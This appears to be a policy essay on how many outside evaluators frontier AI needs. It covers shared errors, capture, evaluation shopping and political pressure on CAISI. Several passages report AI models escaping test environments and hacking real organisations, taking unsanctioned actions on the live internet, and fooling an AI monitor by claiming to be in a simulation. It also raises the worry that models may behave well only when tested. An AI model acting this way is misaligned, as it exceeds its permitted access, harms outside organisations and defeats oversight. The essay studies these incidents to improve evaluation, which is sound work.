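False alarms are probably less of a problem in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so, and a second team can check the record of the attack. Written biology questions give only indirect evidence, and several evaluators using them could all raise the same false alarm.

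### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers have faced a similar problem. Some hoped to make very reliable systems by having separate teams write programs for the same task and using the output that most of the programs produced. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

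Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After the programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs.

On average, each program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some students had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

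The second kind of overlap is harder to prevent. Two biology evaluators could write entirely separate questions and still both miss an ability that is hard to test, such as helping someone notice that an experiment has gone subtly wrong.

A second program was still worth having. The published failure counts imply that one program alone failed on about 700 inputs per million, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. The second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50. With independent errors, the factor would have been nearly 2,000. A fifty-fold improvement is large, but people who cite the experiment against redundancy usually stress the gap between the two factors.

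AI evaluators may get much less than that. Knight and Leveson could compare every answer with that of a carefully checked reference program, but nobody has a list of the dangerous abilities a new model really has. They also tested their students' programs on a million inputs, most of them easy, while an evaluator makes a few difficult judgements. The experiment does show that people who work separately can fail on the same cases without copying one another.

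### What evaluators have in common

The students shared only a specification and similar training. AI evaluators often share much more.

Question sets are the most visible source of shared errors, since a flaw in a public test such as WMDP affects every team that runs it. Test software can also cause them. If a widely used framework such as UK AISI's Inspect cut off long attempts too early, all its users would underestimate the model's capabilities. But popular software also has more users who might notice a bug, so sharing it may reduce each evaluator's own errors while making a shared error more likely.

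AI graders are a newer source of shared mistakes. Two evaluators who use the same language model to grade test answers will both inherit its blind spots, and the model under test may mislead the grader. Anthropic found an example in September 2026, when it ran an AI monitor on the record of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computers. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this as true and would have missed the incident.

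Some reviews now depend on AI systems closely related to the ones under review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Claude's review might catch errors in the argument, but it is a poor check on whether Claude models reason in a biased way. METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident that summer had a similar weakness, because METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI also supplied the computing credits for free.

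Evaluators also recruit from the same few companies and universities, so their staff may have learned the same ideas about which attackers to worry about. They work together, too. METR partners with UK AISI, belongs to a consortium run by NIST and gives technical help to the European AI Office. This cooperation probably makes all of them more competent, but mistaken ideas can spread through it as easily as good ones. Shared funders can add to the overlap even if they don't try to influence any result. If one foundation pays for several evaluators and considers chemical weapons unimportant, all of them may neglect chemistry.

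Information from the developer is the hardest thing to diversify. Every outside evaluator tests the version of the model that the developer supplies and relies on the developer's account of how it was trained. If that account is wrong, ten evaluators may all be wrong together. They also all test the same model, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could mislead any number of them. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the results could be weaker than they looked if the model could detect when it was being tested.

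### The Irregular test environment

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies discovered that they had the same problem because they had hired the same contractor.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests.

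Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, comprising six runs, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were doing simulated hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside cybersecurity evaluator. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

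Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the activity.

Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. This model had also been told that it was offline. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access during a test and hacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). In a statement carried by The News, Meta attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

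There is good evidence that these cases had a common origin. An Irregular spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents at other laboratories from the same environment.

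The accounts differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which staff had unknowingly given a fictional company the name of a real website. Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and mentions a matching name in only one. Most likely, the internet connection was open in several scenarios, and the matching name made one of them particularly likely to go wrong.

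Two other incidents from the same summer are easy to confuse with these, so the table sets out which ones shared Irregular's environment.

| Incident | Test environment | How models reached the internet | Part of the Irregular problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models reach real organisations | Irregular's | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI model breaks into a website | Irregular's | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
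| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacks an organisation | Irregular's | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act outside their limits | UK AISI's | Access allowed on purpose | No |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's | Models exploited an unknown flaw | No |

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in an environment built by the same partner. It dated from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about half a year. One reason is that such events were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, someone who reads 1,000 runs at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one that went wrong. Irregular also had to return results quickly, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

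### What the Irregular case proves

The case shows that one contractor's fault can affect at least three leading developers. The contractor had several customers, but this protected none of them, because each looked only at its own tests, and for months none looked closely enough. Publication eventually helped, because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, and that search led to warnings for others.

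But this was a failure of containment, since the tests were supposed to keep the models away from real systems and did not. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that Irregular's scores were wrong, and such rare events would hardly change an average score. The case is therefore only indirect evidence that a shared evaluator would cause several developers to miss a dangerous ability.

Extra evaluators affect the two kinds of failure differently. If any contractor has a 10% chance of leaving a connection open, three developers who share one contractor face a 10% chance that all three have an incident. If each hires its own, the chance that all three have one falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 27%, by the same arithmetic as for leaks. On average, 0.3 developers have an incident either way. Sharing a contractor makes containment failures come in clusters without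 making them more common, and it also lets one repair protect every customer. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

Missed dangers are different, because one evaluator who notices a dangerous ability can warn everyone else. Clustering is very harmful here because it removes the chance that somebody notices the danger.

An incident at UK AISI shows that a separate evaluator with its own systems can also fail. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise on seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour.

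UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had not clearly told the models how they could use that access, and it had no system designed to watch the runs as they happened. Anthropic and Irregular also lacked clear limits in the instructions and live monitoring that could have stopped the runs. AISI says that its choices about internet access and safeguards were common practice in the field. Evaluators with separate software can therefore still share practices, and a practice that was safe with weaker models may become dangerous for all the evaluators at about the same time.

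In the Irregular case, Anthropic's own pre-release tests for misbehaviour did fail. Anthropic admits that they did not warn it of anything this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Another evaluator might have thought of such an exercise, but only if it had designed its own tests.

### When a second reviewer changed the picture

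Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because METR was preparing an independent investigation. The company's first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found them while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's own staff did this work, so a second method can sometimes correct an error without a second organisation.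 It is less clear whether a company will always do this work when nobody outside will check.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, examining the company's argument instead of repeating its tests. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

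In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but for a different reason. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

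This difference matters despite the shared rating. Good safeguards may also keep a somewhat more capable successor safe, but safety that rests mainly on a model's limited ability to do great harm will weaken with every release. METR also judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. It came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but only because it had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

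The review was limited as an independent check because METR based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so any false statement there could have misled both organisations. METR could correct Anthropic's mistakes of reasoning, which belong to a in the formula, but had little chance of finding a fault in the underlying data, which belongs to c. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication but did not, and Jurkovic and colleagues report no redactions and no changes to their conclusions.

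A second interpretation is especially useful when the evidence is ambiguous. In its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Most of the tests looked at how the models tended to behave, such as whether they would help with misuse or flatter users, rather than how capable they were. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards to make the testing possible.

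Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests related to weapons. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, matched or beat Anthropic's models on many of the tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.

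Two rivals have different tests, different training methods and a good reason to look for each other's weaknesses, so they should be less likely to make the same mistake. But they also have a commercial interest in the outcome, and each knows its own models better, so an unfavourable comparison may partly reflect how the tester set up the test. Both companies acknowledged this kind of difficulty. The exercise also covered models already available to the public, so it could not have influenced the decision to release them. It is better evidence that a different test can reveal new things than that competitors should replace outside evaluators.

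These cases show that a second reviewer can matter, but not how often. They are not a random sample, because people write more about second reviews that changed something than about those that confirmed the first.

### Can extra checks make people careless?

The formula assumes that each evaluator works just as hard after another one joins. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about proposals to protect nuclear sites by adding guards. Besides the risk of shared errors, he described two ways extra protection can backfire.

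People may shirk because they expect someone else to do the work. A guard who knows there is a second patrol may check a door less carefully. People may also take bigger risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had a second seal behind the first in each joint of its booster rockets. Managers were more willing to launch in unusually cold weather because they believed in this backup, but the cold impaired both seals.

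The Irregular incidents look somewhat like shirking. Anthropic and Irregular could each have verified that the test environment was sealed and reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them. Perhaps each thought the other had done the checking, although neither has said so. Irregular now plans to document with its customers exactly how each test is set up.

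A second evaluator helps unless both evaluators become much less careful. With c at 10%, two evaluators do worse than one careful evaluator only if each one's own error rate rises from 10% to more than about 32%. That could happen if both treated the work as a formality, but it is less likely if each publishes under its own name and would be embarrassed to miss something the other found.

Overconfidence could cancel the benefit more easily. In the earlier example, the second evaluator cuts the chance of missing a danger from 19% to 10.9%. If the developer responded by submitting dangerous models for testing about 75% more often, or by relaxing other safeguards to a similar extent, the public would be no safer. Anyone who treats the evaluators as independent will also put the chance of missing a danger at 3.6%, about a third of its true value. Sagan's objection is therefore a good reason not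 to advertise a model as safe merely because three organisations have tested it.

Evaluators can guard against shirking by submitting their findings before they see anyone else's, so that none can rely on another's work. A contract can name the person who must confirm that a test environment is sealed, even if others check it too. It also helps to give the second evaluator a different task, such as reviewing the first one's work. The US government has long had two nuclear weapons laboratories review each other's designs. A reviewer who is expected to find faults has little reason to assume that the first team found them all.

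## Are a few evaluators easier to capture than many?

A reviewer whose job is to find faults may still go easy on a company if she needs it for her next contract or hopes to work there. This is one form of capture, which occurs when an evaluator's work shifts to favour the interests of those it tests, takes money from or reports to. Capture rarely requires a bribe. An evaluator can choose a milder word, leave out an embarrassing point or accept a redaction rather than argue about it, and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

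If there are only two or three evaluators, a company or government that wants gentler findings has few people to win over. But if there are many, a developer can choose the one most likely to give a favourable result, which is known as evaluation shopping. Evidence from other industries suggests that having more testers can make tests more lenient when companies choose and pay their own. This evidence is less relevant when someone else chooses the testers.

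### How evaluators come under pressure

Fees are the most familiar source of pressure. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses in each public report whether it received funding. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular answer, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract, which is why Brundage and colleagues think that a ban on outcome-based pay is not enough.

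METR avoids taking fees from developers by relying mostly on donations, and its rules on donations seem to have become stricter. Under a policy that Barnes described, METR was open to money from AI company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. That wording doesn't mention investors or former employees, who may also own shares.

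Evaluators that take no fees still need access. In early 2026 METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could pull out without the public knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and how hard it fought redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

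METR stands by its conclusions, and because it is open about the pressure it faced, readers can take that into account. Still, a customer or regulator might have found a comparison between the companies very useful, and METR's need for access probably kept some information from the public.

The prospect of a job can have a similar effect. METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, in line with its policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest. Readers then know about the conflict, but they still can't tell whether the evaluator held back. A cooling-off period before evaluators could join a company they had tested would be stricter, but it would make recruitment even harder. As a compromise for people moving from developers to auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent leavers could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor without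 such ties. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

Donors can put pressure on several evaluators at once if they fund them all. METR lists many supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it regards this breadth as a protection. UK AISI is also a supporter, so a government evaluator helps pay for a private one that ought to be a check on it. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find danger, which could push evaluators towards alarm. METR has more than once agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which suggests that this pressure, if it exists, has not determined its findings.

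Government institutes don't need fees or donations, but they have political superiors. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American industry and answers to the White House. UK AISI's budget depends on ministers who have their own plans for the AI industry. UK AISI's best protection is probably its openness. Brundage and colleagues single it out among government evaluators for publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings, which would make a sudden change of tone easier to notice. They suggest that a future body overseeing auditors have varied funding and a board whose members several governments could appoint and remove.

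### Why dividing the work can make collusion harder

Economists have studied a similar problem in the regulation of industries such as gas, electricity and water. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that a government can protect itself against capture by splitting a regulator's powers among several regulators, even if none of them is especially public-spirited. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, later explained the intuition in plainer terms:

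1. A government hires a regulator to find out something a company would rather hide, such as how low its costs really are. If the regulator reports it, the government can cut the company's profits.
2. The company gains from the regulator's silence, so it can offer the regulator a share of that gain.
3. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to make a truthful report worth more than the company's offer, which is expensive.
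4. Suppose the government now divides the job between two regulators. If one reports truthfully, the other will find it harder or impossible to make a deal with the company.
5. Neither regulator takes this side effect into account, but the government can. Deals become harder to make, so it can keep both regulators honest more cheaply.

An AI developer could face the same difficulty. Suppose two evaluators have each found a dangerous ability in its model, and the developer would gain $10 million from hiding it, but only if both stayed silent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the second will publish, the first one's silence is worth at most $5 million to it. It could offer a renewed contract or earlier access to the next model instead of cash.

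The argument's main weakness, which Laffont himself identifies, is that it assumes the regulators do not collude with each other. If they colluded perfectly, the company would in effect be dealing with a single regulator again. Frontier AI evaluators often work together, so they could easily agree informally on how critical to be.

Laffont also warns that regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours. If METR reviewed Apollo Research's work one month and Apollo reviewed METR's the next, both might be lenient. One-way reviews would be safer. Another option is to give evaluators opposing roles. Laffont describes an argument by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that an official who has found evidence for a project, and will earn a reward if it goes ahead, has no reason to look for evidence against it. A government therefore gets better information by assigning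 each side of the case to a different person. With AI, one team could try to show that a model is dangerous and another that it is safe.

Another assumption in Laffont and Martimort's theory, that the regulators all work for the government, probably matters more for AI. It means the company can't get rid of the stricter regulator. AI developers choose their outside evaluators, so they can usually drop a stricter one.

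### Why rivals may compete to please

When developers choose their evaluators, having more to choose from can make matters worse even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each has a 20% chance of mistakenly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of a favourable report on such a model. If it can hire three in private and publish only the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 49%, and with ten it rises to about 89%.

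If all three evaluators had to publish, however, the chance that none of them raised an alarm would be only 0.8%. Evaluation shopping therefore depends on the developer being able to bury results, which a silent exit option allows. Requiring developers to enter every evaluation in a public register before it began could take away much of that power, however many evaluators there were.

Some evaluators may also be lenient on purpose, though concern for their reputation usually restrains them. Suppose a lenient report would win a $1 million contract, but there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes it and the evaluator loses all its future business. If that business is worth $20 million, the expected loss is $2 million, which is more than the contract is worth. If new competitors reduce the value of that business to $5 million, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the evaluator can expect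 to profit from leniency.

Competition can also make reputation matter more, because customers can punish a careless evaluator only if they have another to turn to. But this helps only if customers want accurate results. An investor choosing between two analysts probably wants them, but a company that needs a certificate may not.

### What happened when testers got more competitors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the market. A third, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study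 how the two older agencies responded.

As Fitch's share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and investors learned less from those ratings about the value of bonds. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less accurately. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, companies with risky ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safe ones when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Shopping around for ratings does not explain this well, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds in the US whether or not the company paid. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable.

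The result is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were unusual in some other way. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for example by using only Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict its later growth. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used its own controls for such differences and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

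Becker and Milbourn also cite two studies in which competition seems to have helped. In one, ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. In the other, competition had good effects among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their work, not by the companies they analyse.

There is much more data on vehicle emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, most of them repair shops. Car owners chose where to go, so a garage that failed a car risked losing the owner's testing and repair business. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should fail. The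 first nearby competitor had about three times the average effect.

Competition for customers very probably caused the leniency. Some facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and these did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby. The effect also disappeared for cars from model year 2001 onwards, which had to meet a stricter rule that made cheating harder. For AI, this suggests that clear test rules that leave little discretion may protect against capture better than limiting the number of evaluators.

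Nearby competitors increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. New garages with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones, and on the published figures they became the more lenient group only when they had about five or more competitors. Newcomers may therefore become lax when they have to compete for customers.

The best evidence for having a single tester comes from vehicle inspections in Chile. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that inspectors began to misreport as soon as they had competition. Giving each market to one firm lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse, and firms could still compete for each market in advance. A government could copy this by inviting bids for a fixed-term contract to test for one kind of AI risk.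 But Chilean officials can compare the approval rates of firms in different markets, whereas a single national AI evaluator would have no counterpart.

### When someone else chose and paid the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system, randomly placing about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

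Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, instead of letting the plant choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

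Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors or from changing how many there were. But Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes together, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements.

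These cases suggest that who chooses and pays a tester matters more than how many testers there are. Auditors in Gujarat hid most violations when plants hired them and told the truth much more often when someone else did. More competition seems to have harmed ratings that companies paid for and helped analysis that investors paid for, though one study disputes the finding about ratings. The Chilean case is a partial exception, since changing the number of inspectors made a difference there.

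### How far the lessons carry over to AI

AI evaluators currently face less pressure to be lenient than garages do. A car owner needs a pass, but a developer can release its model without the report that most AI evaluations produce. The pressure on evaluators will grow if governments make release depend on an outside finding, as the FRONTIER Act could.

Checking an AI evaluator's work is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again. A second team could rerun a test if the developer kept the same version of the model and gave the team access to it. But an evaluator can run every test correctly and still soften its judgement of the results. Rerunning the tests would not reveal that, so a third party would have to read the same evidence and reach its own conclusion.

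Reputation is probably a weaker restraint in AI too. Bond ratings are eventually tested, because some companies default. Catastrophes caused by AI should be so rare that an evaluator could be too lenient for years without anyone finding out. In the meantime, readers can judge the evaluator's methods only if it publishes enough about them.

Motives also differ, since rating agencies and garages are businesses, while METR and SecureBio are non-profits that many people join because they worry about AI. Such people may resist commercial pressure better than a garage owner would. The lessons from other industries therefore apply most directly to the commercial auditors now entering the field. They apply to non-profits mainly because evaluators need access from the developer, who can withdraw it much as a client can stop paying a fee.

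### Too few clients for the usual limits

In other kinds of auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees is often a warning sign, because the firm may be afraid of losing that client. Brundage and colleagues think an AI auditor may need a higher limit, since there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator whose fees came equally from the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17% from each, which is above both limits.

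The table shows how much of an evaluator's fees would have to come from other work to meet each limit, if its frontier clients all paid the same amount.

| Frontier clients | Share of fees from each, with no other work | Other work needed to meet a 15% limit | Other work needed to meet a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 40% |

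Adding evaluators makes each one more dependent on each client. If six developers each hire three evaluators, there are 18 contracts. Three evaluators would have six clients each, but 18 would have only one each. A developer could also replace one of 18 evaluators more easily than one of three. As long as evaluators depend on fees from the companies they test, this is a good argument for having only a few.

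A large firm can easily meet the limits, but that doesn't guarantee its independence. Accenture has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, so fees from Anthropic would be a tiny share. Yet its planned investment in embedded evaluation gives it a strong reason to keep its partnership with Anthropic. Large firms also sell many other services, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep a strict boundary between auditing and work such as consulting.

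A limit on fees would also not cover non-cash help, such as free use of models. The $400,000 bill for AI agents in METR and Redwood Research's work at OpenAI equals roughly 5% of what METR spent in 2024. A developer could cover a bill of that size without it counting as a fee. Evaluators could solve this by publishing the market value of everything they receive from each developer.

Paying evaluators from a common pool would break the financial link between a developer and its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost $1 million or more. Three such audits a year at each of six developers would cost at least $18 million in total, or $3 million per developer, which the companies could easily afford.

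If evaluators are paid from a common fund, their independence depends partly on who runs it. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, frontier companies would pay into such a fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring them together and provide the first money. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing that company's fee. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so an evaluator that annoyed all of them might still lose its funding. If a regulator collected a levy and ran the fund, developers would have less influence over evaluators, but politicians would have more.

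Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This would probably work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy, however many people are harmed.

These funds would do little to reduce evaluation shopping if developers still chose who received the money. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on new ways of paying auditors. The six companies in the White House accord can still choose and pay their own auditors.

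## What is lost when one of a few evaluators is silenced or fails?

An evaluator can do honest work and still lose its budget, its director or its permission to publish. The damage depends heavily on how many others are testing the same models. In the earlier example, where shared faults and individual mistakes each had a 10% chance, going from two evaluators to one raises the chance of missing a dangerous model from 10.9% to 19%, while going from three to two hardly changes it. If the last evaluator also stops, nobody outside the developer is left to notice the danger.

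CAISI, the US government's testing centre, kept working in 2026, but it lost two directors within four months, and officials reportedly restricted what it could publish.

### CAISI from April to November 2026

In April the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of CAISI. The White House had him removed after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced him, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

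CAISI seemed to be growing for a few weeks. It signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards, and specialists from elsewhere in government could take part in the testing. The same month, the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

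On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. CAISI's parent department is only consulted on the design of these arrangements, and the NSA's director does not have to consult it about individual models.

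A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The order contains no such instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, adds that some officials thought the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

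Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials about this on 26 June. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praises the NSA's expertise but asks the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish as much of it as possible.

Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. Meanwhile, the acting director was Arvind Raman, who also directs NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. On 4 August, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish its new framework for vetting models and that only a select group of companies would see it.

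By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd had addressed his letter to the same two men. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited them to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so White House involvement probably began before the executive order.

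The Associated Press described the results on 8 November in a story carried by ABC News. Two former officials said that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director more than three months after Fall left.

The order, the letter and the resignation are on the public record. Accounts of the new reporting line and the instruction to stop publishing come mainly from unnamed officials, so their exact terms are uncertain. Officials could make such changes easily because no statute sets out CAISI's duties. Transformer reports that a bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write those duties into law. That would make the centre harder to sideline, but it would protect the public reports only if the law also required them.

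### Why the government might want the NSA in charge

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and defends American ones, so it knows a lot about which attacks work. CAISI has strong technical staff but is tiny by comparison. Few people dispute that the NSA should help test models for cyberattack capabilities, and Budd calls its expertise critical.

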